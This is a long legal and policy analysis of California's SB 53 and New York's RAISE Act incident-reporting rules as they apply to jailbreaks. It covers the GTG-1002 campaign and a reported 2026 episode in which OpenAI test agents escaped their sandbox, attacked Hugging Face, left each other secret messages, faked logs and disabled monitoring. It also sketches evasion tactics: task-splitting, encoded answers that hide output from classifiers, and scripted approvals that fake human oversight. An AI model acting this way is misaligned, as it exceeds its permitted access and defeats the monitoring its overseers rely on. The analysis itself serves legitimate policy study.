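The Midas Project based its accusation on a comparison of the Preparedness Framework with the system card. OpenAI had published both on its websites, so the group needed no leak, subpoena or access to the company's systems. Fortune reported on the dispute five days after the release. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the comparison exposed a badly drafted safety commitment and made the company defend its interpretation in public.

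Even with the publicity, outsiders did not know how many employees had used the model, what the Safety Advisory Group had read, or when OpenAI noticed the ambiguity. The attorney general could demand those records, but publishing the two documents did not oblige anyone to demand them.

The comparison also depended on OpenAI's openness. SB 53 does not specifically require a developer to admit that its internal monitoring is inadequate or that its framework is unclear. Other developers could conclude that it is safer to disclose less. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model with High cyber safeguards, still has a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment.

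OpenAI made the promise much less precise in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it now treats as its legal framework. The document describes three tiers of risk from losing control of a model, most of which it calls "exploratory", but attaches no specific safeguards to any of them. It also had to meet European requirements, so the February dispute may not explain the wording. But anyone who compared it with a system card would find no equivalent of the clause that the Midas Project had used.

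## Is misuse through a jailbreak a reportable critical safety incident?

A jailbreak is not by itself a critical safety incident under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so a developer that discovers one usually has no duty to report it to either state. The duty arises mainly when someone uses the jailbreak to cause a type of catastrophe listed in the acts. Both acts impose this duty directly, so it applies regardless of what the developer promised in its framework.

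### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, as reproduced by AGORA, has four parts, none of which mentions jailbreaks or misuse. New York copied them almost word for word.

One kind of incident is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury. Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the developer's systems, which lets a thief run the model without the developer's classifiers or account bans. The developer doesn't have to report the theft until it leads to death or injury. A jailbreak normally falls outside this category because the attacker only sends text to the model. Using a developer's fine-tuning service to train away refusals is a closer case because it changes the weights of the customer's version. The state would have to show that the change was unauthorized,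 even though the developer sold the service, and that it led to death or injury.

Another kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This is the main way a jailbreak can become reportable, because catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The harm must already have happened, but it is less clear how much harm is enough. Suppose a jailbroken model helps a man make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds of people. He releases it in a railway station, but good ventilation limits the deaths to four. It is unclear whether those deaths would be enough to make the incident reportable.

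On a narrow reading, the catastrophic risk was the risk of more than 50 casualties, which did not occur, so the developer has nothing to report. On a broader reading, a risk of that size existed and partly materialized, so the four deaths are reportable harm. The narrow reading is closer to the text, since SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome. The broader one better fits the aim described in the California Legislature committee analysis of September 2025, which was to identify potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. A cautious developer would report the deaths, because a penalty and a scandal would hurt it far more than filing a report.

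The definition also covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", for which a single injury is enough. The committee analysis describes loss of control as a model acting harmfully without a human directly controlling it, but a jailbroken model usually has a malicious human in control. The state could still argue that a developer loses control of its model when a user defeats the safeguards. On that reading, a jailbreak that led to one broken arm would be reportable, and the threshold of 50 casualties would hardly matter for misuse.

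The last kind of incident occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The definition does not require harm, but it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. In most jailbreaks, the user deceives the model, but the model does not deceive its developer. However, a user could persuade a model to write its answers in a code that the output classifier cannot read. The model would then be hiding its answers from the developer's monitoring, and the definition does not require it to act on its own initiative. If those answers gave real help with a pathogen, the developer might have to report the jailbreak even if nobody was harmed. This is an aggressive reading, because the category seems aimed at models that turn against their developers, but the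 wording does not rule it out.

### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to five cases, assuming that each involves a frontier model and that both laws are in force.

| Case | Reportable? | To whom, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a universal jailbreak, with no known harm | No, unless the deception category applies | Nobody |
| A tester obtains dangerous biological help | No | Nobody |
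| A state-backed group uses a jailbroken model for cyber-espionage, as in the GTG-1002 campaign | Probably not | Nobody |
| A jailbreak contributes to a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon | Yes | California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; New York's DIGIT within 72 hours; a suitable authority within 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger |
| A criminal uses a jailbroken model in a $40 million fraud | No | Nobody |

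Suppose a researcher posts a universal jailbreak on Monday that gets a model to answer almost any question about dangerous pathogens. Thousands of people copy it before the developer blocks it on Thursday. The developer knows of no resulting harm, so it has no critical safety incident to report. If it learned six months later that someone had used those answers to carry out a biological attack, the reporting deadlines would start from that discovery.

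The tester's case is simpler because she works for the developer, nobody makes the pathogen, and the developer fixes the weakness. If she found the weakness during a risk assessment before the model's release, the transparency report should summarise the assessment's results, but the state does not receive an incident report.

Now suppose that a stranger gets the same help, and the developer's monitoring shows him asking where to buy the equipment. The 24-hour rule applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", so a critical safety incident must already have occurred. Read literally, the rule leaves a gap here, because nobody has been harmed yet, so there is no such incident and the 24-hour deadline does not start.

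The legislature's committee seems to have expected a different result. In its September analysis, it gives the example of a developer that detects its model "helped develop a bioweapon", and concludes that the developer must immediately notify law enforcement. A court could use that analysis to interpret the rule more broadly, but the example does not appear in the law. Most developers would surely call the police anyway, but a legal duty matters for one that hesitates, perhaps because it is unsure whether the user is serious or worries about the user's privacy.

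Even a mass-casualty attack is reportable only if it meets the other conditions. Suppose a jailbroken model helps a man plan an attack with conventional explosives, and he kills 60 people. The weapon is not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The man directed the attack himself, so the model did not commit murder without human oversight. The developer would have to report the attack only if a court accepted the argument that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control.

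The fraud is not reportable because it causes no physical injury, a human directs it, and the loss is 4 percent of the $1 billion threshold. Even without human direction, it would not be reportable, because the loss would still be too small.

### GTG-1002 and human oversight

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The attackers got round the model's safeguards by splitting their work into tasks that looked harmless on their own and pretending to be testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping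 in for a few important decisions.

The campaign took place before SB 53 took effect, so Anthropic had no duty under that law to report it. A similar campaign today would probably not be reportable either. Anthropic described no deaths or injuries and did not estimate the damage in dollars. Stolen data might count as lost property, because the law covers intangible property, but its value is very hard to estimate because the value of something like a chemical formula could depend heavily on who steals it.

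Even if the loss exceeded $1 billion, the state would have to show that the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The state could point out that the model worked too fast for its operators to check most of what it did. The developer could reply that the operators made the most important decisions by choosing the targets and approving the main steps. The developer's argument seems stronger, because meaningful human intervention alone would take the attack outside the clause, even if the operators did not supervise the rest of it.

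Because of this condition, the law can treat two equally damaging attacks differently, and the developer has to work out how closely the attacker was involved. Its logs would show the messages the model received, but not whether a person or a program sent them. An attacker could use a short program to reply "continue" whenever the model asks for approval. The developer might then mistake an unsupervised attack for a supervised one and decide not to report it.

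One reason for the condition is that frontier models, unlike earlier technologies, can operate with little or no human prompting, as the September analysis stresses. Another is that it may spare developers from having to investigate every huge cyberattack in which someone had asked a model to correct a few lines of code, though the law already excludes such trivial help by requiring that the model "materially contribute" to the harm.

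The condition also fits poorly with the danger that Wiener, SB 53's author, described. At the hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a legislator asked him for the worst scenarios he had in mind, and he mentioned models that "make it easier" to shut down the banking system or the electric grid. A model can make an attack easier even when a human directs every step, but the final definition may not cover that kind of help.

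### When the deadline starts

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery of the incident, while New York's 72-hour deadline runs from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026).

Suppose an attacker releases a toxin on 1 March 2027 and 70 people become seriously ill. On 12 April, the police ask a developer for the attacker's chat logs, and within hours its staff find a jailbreak followed by detailed instructions for making the toxin. Those facts probably establish a reasonable belief that a safety incident has occurred, so the developer must report to New York by 15 April. If it also "discovered" the incident on 12 April, its California deadline is 27 April. But SB 53, the California law, does not define discovery, so the developer could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only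 on 1 May, when its experts concluded that the model's help had made a material difference. That would move its California deadline to 16 May. New York's "reasonable belief" wording leaves less room for this kind of delay.

Neither state would receive a report during the six weeks before the police visit, because both deadlines depend on what the developer knows. A company that monitors its users poorly will discover and report fewer incidents.

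If the logs also show that the attacker has given more of the toxin to friends, the developer must alert a suitable authority, probably the police, within 24 hours. According to the September analysis, the developer would still have to report to California's Office of Emergency Services within the usual 15 days. It may file an amended report in either state if it learns more, so it does not need to finish its investigation before the first deadline.

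Whether a developer must report an incident also depends on the size of the model. If the attacker had jailbroken a model below the computing threshold, California would encourage but not require the developer to report the incident, even if the developer were as large as OpenAI.

### What the state asks for and what it has published

The California Office of Emergency Services' page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can already report critical safety incidents confidentially.

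Under SB 53, the reporting system must collect four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's act has the same list. A developer could therefore submit a complete report on a biological attack without saying which safeguard failed, how long the jailbreak had worked, or whether its own testers had already found it. Officials who wanted those details would have to ask for them separately.

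A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak could report it through the portal herself, although she would struggle to explain why it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. The annual summary covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so the official figures could leave out some that the public reported.

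Cal OES has not posted a count or summary of reports on its page. Its annual reports to the legislature and governor, in which it must combine and anonymise the information, begin on 1 January 2027, and New York's begin a year later. Cal OES will find it difficult to preserve anonymity if there are very few incidents. If it reported a single biological attack involving a frontier model, most readers would know which company was involved, so it might have to leave out the details most useful to other developers.

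### How lawmakers narrowed the definitions

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered more events. The California Legislature's July 2025 analysis describes a version that required developers to report any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt.

| | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
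| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Cyberattacks within catastrophic risk | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
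| Scale of a catastrophe | More than 100 people or $1 billion, from one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from one incident |

The change to the cyberattack clause matters most for jailbreaks. The July text would have covered a sufficiently damaging attack even if the attacker had supervised every step. Its phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would also have allowed the state to add up related harms. If one gang had used a largely autonomous model to steal from many companies, the combined thefts might have reached $1 billion. The final law arguably treats each theft as a separate incident.

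Lawmakers widened the definition in one respect by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. The San Francisco Public Press reported that a committee chair had questioned the higher figure at a hearing.

The injury requirement for stolen weights came from amendments on 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly passed the bill. Wiener's spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions that led to the changes. But Wiener said he could not recall many details, and his staff would not say who had asked for particular edits.

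New York's original bill was much broader. An early State Senate text defined a "safety incident" as one of four events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Two of the four were relevant to jailbreaks: "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" and "unauthorized use of a frontier model". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, confirms that both were still in the version the legislature passed in June 2025.

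Under that version, a developer might well have had to report the published universal jailbreak within 72 hours. A classifier is a technical control, and an attack that defeats it on nearly every biological question looks like a critical failure. The GTG-1002 campaign also looks like unauthorized use, and the state could have argued that it showed an increased risk of much larger attacks. The $40 million fraud would have been harder to include, because it might be weak evidence of a risk of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

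New York replaced this definition with California's in March 2026. Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Her complaint was justified for the incident clause, which did not explain when a failure became critical. Two developers could have seen the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether to report it. A list of examples would have addressed that problem without requiring developers to wait for deaths before reporting.

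Congress could restore part of what the states removed. The July 2026 text of the federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would make theft of weights and loss of control reportable even if they caused no injury. According to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. The fourth, harm from a catastrophic risk, is the most relevant to jailbreaks, so a universal jailbreak with no known victims would usually remain unreportable under the federal bill too.

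### Should developers have to report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The main argument for reporting near misses is that catastrophes are too rare to learn from. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that researchers and attackers find 20 universal jailbreaks a year in the leading models, and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. There would then be one such attack every 25 years on average. A state that required reports of the jailbreaks would have 500 cases to study in that time, instead of having to wait for an attack to get its first.

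Aviation shows how dangerous it can be to keep near misses private. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Jailbreaks can also work on several companies' models, so a developer that shares its discovery of one could help protect its competitors' users.

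The case for early reporting is especially clear when a model's weights are stolen, because a report filed after someone has used the model to build a weapon comes too late to prevent the theft from doing harm. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a group that sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone who fully controlled a stolen model could remove its safeguards by training it further. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called the theft of weights a "huge, huge red flag".

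The argument is harder to apply to jailbreaks because there are so many of them. Suppose a developer handles 500 million requests a day, and one in 50 million gets past its safeguards against weapons help. If each of these were reportable, that company alone would file 10 reports a day, or 3,650 a year. DIGIT's small staff could not investigate them all. A rule limited to universal jailbreaks on released models would produce far fewer reports. When OpenAI's testers attacked the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, they found six jailbreaks that worked on every sample request.

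Reporting jailbreaks also creates a security risk, because a state database of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but that would not stop a hacker. SB 53's specific requirement to limit access to staff who need to know covers only reports about internal use, so lawmakers would have to extend it to incident reports. They could also let developers leave out the exact wording of an attack, since officials could still learn a good deal from its type, how long it worked and which safeguards it defeated.

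Even without that wording, published reports, like published test scores, could help attackers choose a model. The counts might also mislead readers, because a company that reported eight universal jailbreaks may have looked harder than one that reported none. Delayed, anonymous summaries would reduce both problems but give customers less information for comparing developers.

A duty to report jailbreaks could discourage developers from looking for them. People outside a company will usually notice a mass-casualty attack, but the company's own testers may be the only people who know about a jailbreak. If the company had to report every jailbreak its testers found, and perhaps face an investigation, managers would have a reason to order less testing.

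US aviation handles this problem by separating learning from punishment. After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which pilots and other staff voluntarily report near misses to NASA. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. The FAA generally does not use the reports to punish people, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported them within 10 days. Accidents and crimes are not protected.

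The state AI laws offer nothing similar. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to other state agencies, and New York's DIGIT must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can seek penalties. Developers would probably report near misses more fully if the law barred the state from using reports made promptly and honestly against them. The protection would need limits, or a company could switch off a promised classifier and avoid a penalty by reporting the jailbreaks that followed.

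In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board also requires aircraft operators to report some events immediately even if nobody is hurt, including in-flight fires and flight control failures. A similar rule for AI could cover stolen weights and universal jailbreaks that unlock expert-level help with weapons in a released model. The comparison has limits, because attackers can learn from published weaknesses. Software security has more experience with this problem, and researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately and wait for a repair before they publish it. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by requiring a confidential report within days and allowing publication only after the developer has fixed the jailbreak.

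## What did California do after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It ran the models as agents, which pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, in an environment with no intended route to the open internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days.

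OpenAI itself had removed the safeguards against misuse, and no user tricked the models into attacking anyone, so this was not a jailbreak. The attack is relevant here because it tested SB 53's rules on reporting incidents and following a framework, and because California eventually sued OpenAI under older, more general laws.

### Why the state did not require a report

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, so any required report would have been due by 5 August at the latest. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

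SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody. No one suggested that the damage came close to the $1 billion that would count as a catastrophe.

Another reason, according to KQED, is that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. The exclusion covers only incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and only if the developer designed the test to provoke such deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking instead.

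The deception category may fit the attack, and it does not require an injury. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state would still have to show that this demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents attacking another company without human direction is fairly good evidence of such a risk.

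Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why an attack by a developer's own models, which hid some of their actions, should be exempt.

The office's view does not bind a court, but it would make a penalty for failing to report hard to win, because OpenAI could point out that the agency in charge of reporting had not wanted a report. New York copied California's definition, so the same attack would raise the same question there after January 2027.

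By the August hearing, SB 53 was in its eighth month. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI also had a duty to follow its framework. Within days of the announcement, several AI safety experts told Fortune that the attack appeared to show models at the Critical level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI had pledged to halt development until it had worked out better controls.

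The attack fits only part of the Critical definition for cybersecurity. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, but they also used stolen credentials, and one attack is weak evidence that they could break into many well-defended systems. The attack better fits the part about carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal, because OpenAI had asked the agents to do well on a test and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. People could still disagree about how new the attack was and how well defended Hugging Face was.

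OpenAI did not place any model at that level until 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra had reached it. Under the framework, OpenAI decides when a model crosses the threshold, so it could argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun in July.

OpenAI's monitoring is harder to defend. After the attack, the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), a republished NPR report.

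Even a clear breach of the Preparedness Framework might not have violated SB 53. In May, OpenAI had designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework, and that document does not contain the automatic halt. The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the wording of a promise, but here the state would also have had to show that the promise to halt was in the framework OpenAI had designated.

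### Calls to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the attack, they publicly called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local. A stricter law would make OpenAI's competitors disclose incidents, which OpenAI was already doing voluntarily.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode argued that work on compulsory audits would have started under SB 1047. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

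Updating SB 53 would not take much drafting. Its July 2025 wording, which counted damage to money or property, would probably have made the Hugging Face attack reportable, and so would the definition in the federal FRONTIER Act. Neither would help much with jailbreaks, because a person usually directs the model in those cases.

In the autumn, Newsom signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards and an executive order to speed up the state's oversight of AI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The order calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. Two years earlier, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

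### The investigation

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes an inquiry into "cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models", not just the attack on Hugging Face.

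By then, OpenAI had also disclosed unexpected activity by its agents on websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and Anthropic and Meta had found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Attorneys general elsewhere were asking questions too, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand from several of them.

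In response to the subpoena, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI counted these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state claims it otherwise received very little. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had sent it only "self-serving blog posts" and other public material, along with a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI maintains that it has cooperated, but the state's account suggests that a subpoena can be a slow way to check on a developer that has good lawyers. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena, apparently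 without most of the records he wanted. In a lawsuit, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce them.

### What the state pleaded

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It was the first suit by any state over the cyberattacks, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times.

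California sued under the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, not under SB 53. Those are the two laws listed in the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which is the amount in the Unfair Competition Law, rather than the $1 million available under SB 53.

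SB 53 could still help the state's case. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff can prove that a practice was unlawful by showing that it violated another statute. But Bonta's office stressed the words "unfair" and "fraudulent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

The state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight". In the weeks before the attack, according to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

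The state may also be relying on OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news page, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework calls for. The main press reports on the suit do not mention this allegation, so it needs some caution. It is plausible, because Headwaters Wire cites the complaint for it and gets other details right, and it fits the rest of the state's case.

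Bonta also argues that OpenAI's conduct made the attack "entirely foreseeable", because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. According to KPBS, he further accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but the state included this accusation in a suit under general law.

### OpenAI's defence

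OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

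The point about other companies helps OpenAI somewhat against the claim of unfairness, because a court might hesitate to call its conduct unreasonable if every careful developer had the same problem. It does not help against the claim of deception, because a company that promised constant oversight cannot excuse failing to provide it by showing that others lacked it too. It may even hurt OpenAI on the question of foreseeability, since a problem known throughout the industry is easier to foresee.

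The independent report also has limits that weaken it as a defence. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Both are among the main questions in the lawsuit.

The case was still at an early stage in late November, and no court has decided whether OpenAI broke any law. On 22 November, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

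### How a framework becomes evidence

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework. In a deception case, the framework is one of many public statements that a court can compare with the facts. A claim of unfairness or nuisance does not require a public statement.

| | Duty to follow a framework (SB 53) | Deception (Unfair Competition Law) | Unfairness and public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
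| What the state has to show | The developer did not do what its framework requires | A statement was likely to mislead the public | The conduct did, or threatened, too much harm |
| Which documents matter | The framework that the law covers | Any public statement, including a blog post | None, though a document can show that the developer knew of the danger |
| What the state can win | Up to $1 million per violation | Court orders, repayment and $2,500 per violation | The same for unfairness; for nuisance, an order to remove the danger |

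The deception claim avoids the difficulty over OpenAI's two frameworks, because a promise of monitoring in the Preparedness Framework can mislead a customer whether or not OpenAI designated the document under SB 53. The claim also avoids SB 53's defence for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent even if the company believed it, because the test is whether it was likely to deceive the public.

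Vague wording still protects a developer. It is hard to show that a promise of "appropriate" monitoring deceived anyone, just as it is hard to show that the developer broke it.

A developer could lose on the claims about conduct even if it had no framework or followed a weak one perfectly. One test that California courts use for unfairness weighs the harm from a practice against its usefulness. A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society. Weighing harm against benefit in this way is close to the duty of reasonable care that lawmakers left out of SB 53.

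The total penalty is hard to predict because it depends on what a court counts as a violation. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, counting each of 80 incidents once would bring the total to $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Counting each of the more than 17,000 automated actions in the Hugging Face attack would bring it to more than $85 million. A court could also count the people whom a statement misled.

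Bonta wants a judge to take away OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and to order the company to ensure that it tests and develops its models safely. That order may matter more than any money. A judge who granted it would have to decide what safe testing involves. That decision would be a kind of standard, although it would bind only OpenAI and come from a court instead of a legislature or an expert agency.

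### Could the same claims reach weak misuse safeguards?

Bonta's suit is about OpenAI's experiments, not its safeguards against misuse. In the complaint, the state acknowledges that OpenAI tries to reduce the danger from its models by putting safeguards in the versions it releases, but objects that the company "deliberately omits or removes" them during experiments. When he announced the subpoena, however, Bonta said that developers have a legal responsibility not to "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", including after release. A model that helps a criminal carry out an attack because its filters are weak arguably enables that attack.

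The deception claim would transfer most easily to misuse safeguards. Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test its biological safeguards before every release, and an employee reveals that the company skipped the last three tests. The state would need the advertisement and the test records, but it would not need to prove that anyone had misused the model or decide how strong the safeguards should have been. The claim would also cover statements made outside a framework, such as a chief executive's boast that the filters are "nearly impossible" to get past.

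A claim about conduct would be harder to win after a jailbreak. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, so no outside criminal shared the blame. The developer of a jailbroken model could argue that the attacker caused the harm by choosing to commit a crime and working to defeat the safeguards. The state could reply that misuse safeguards exist to stop such people. That seems right to me as policy, but a court might still hesitate to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime.

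The state would also have to show that the safeguard was too weak. Suppose a better output classifier would cost $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an attack costing $20 billion from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The expected saving would be

(0.002 − 0.001) × $20 billion = $20 million,

so leaving the classifier out would look unreasonable. But nobody knows those probabilities, and a red-team test does not supply them. The difficulty of measuring robustness, which helped to keep a performance standard out of SB 53, would return as an argument between expert witnesses.

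A case would be easier to win if the developer's safeguard were plainly bad, especially if the developer knew that its competitors' filters lasted far longer. General law could then partly substitute for a legal minimum, though usually only after an incident had drawn the attorney general's attention.

### Does the suit discourage candour?

Bonta's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, according to Broadband Breakfast. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Those warnings help to show that the company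 could have foreseen this attack.

A lawyer at another developer might draw an awkward lesson. A framework that carefully describes how a model could help someone make a pathogen is also proof that the developer knew of the danger. Suppose three developers all fail to monitor their agents during tests:

- One promises constant monitoring, so the state can accuse it of deception.
- Another admits that it does not monitor tests yet. It has deceived nobody, but the state can use the admission to show that it knew about the weakness.
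- A third promises "appropriate" monitoring, which gives the state little to use on either point.

The third developer has told the public the least, and its own documents put it at the least legal risk. SB 53 creates the same incentive to be vague, but general law extends it to blog posts, research papers and voluntary policies, where OpenAI and Anthropic have put many of their most detailed commitments. A developer can stop publishing these documents, though it cannot legally withdraw its SB 53 framework.

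A company can also get into legal trouble by saying too little. Bonta complains in the suit about OpenAI's "lack of transparency", and he sued after deciding that the company had not told him enough. If OpenAI had admitted before July that it did not watch its test agents closely, the state would have had a weaker case for deception, and OpenAI might have come under pressure to fix the problem in time. On 16 September, the company published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Hindustan Times. How well it keeps to that while the state is suing it will be better evidence of the suit's effect on candour than its lawyers' statements.

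Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by barring the state from using a developer's prompt, accurate report of a weakness as evidence that the developer acted unfairly. Developers would then have less reason to hide a failed safeguard test. The state could still use false promises as evidence of deception, and developers would remain responsible for the consequences of a failure if the state could prove its case with other evidence.

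## Does publication lead to better safeguards?

Publishing a framework makes a model harder to misuse only if someone reads it, understands it and acts in a way that gives the developer a reason to improve. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) calls this sequence an "action cycle". The book examines eighteen disclosure policies, including food labels, company accounts and school report cards, and finds that some worked and others were costly failures.

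A disclosure policy can also change people's behaviour without achieving its aim. Fung and colleagues give the example of shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, so the labels do not reduce heart disease.

Disclosure about misuse safeguards could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one developer reports that its biology filter wrongly refuses 4 percent of harmless questions, and a rival reports 1 percent. A university laboratory reads both reports and switches to the rival, whose filter is also easier to get past. The first developer notices the lost customer and loosens its own filter. Every step of the cycle has worked, but both models are now easier to misuse than the first developer's model was originally.

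### Where the cycle could break

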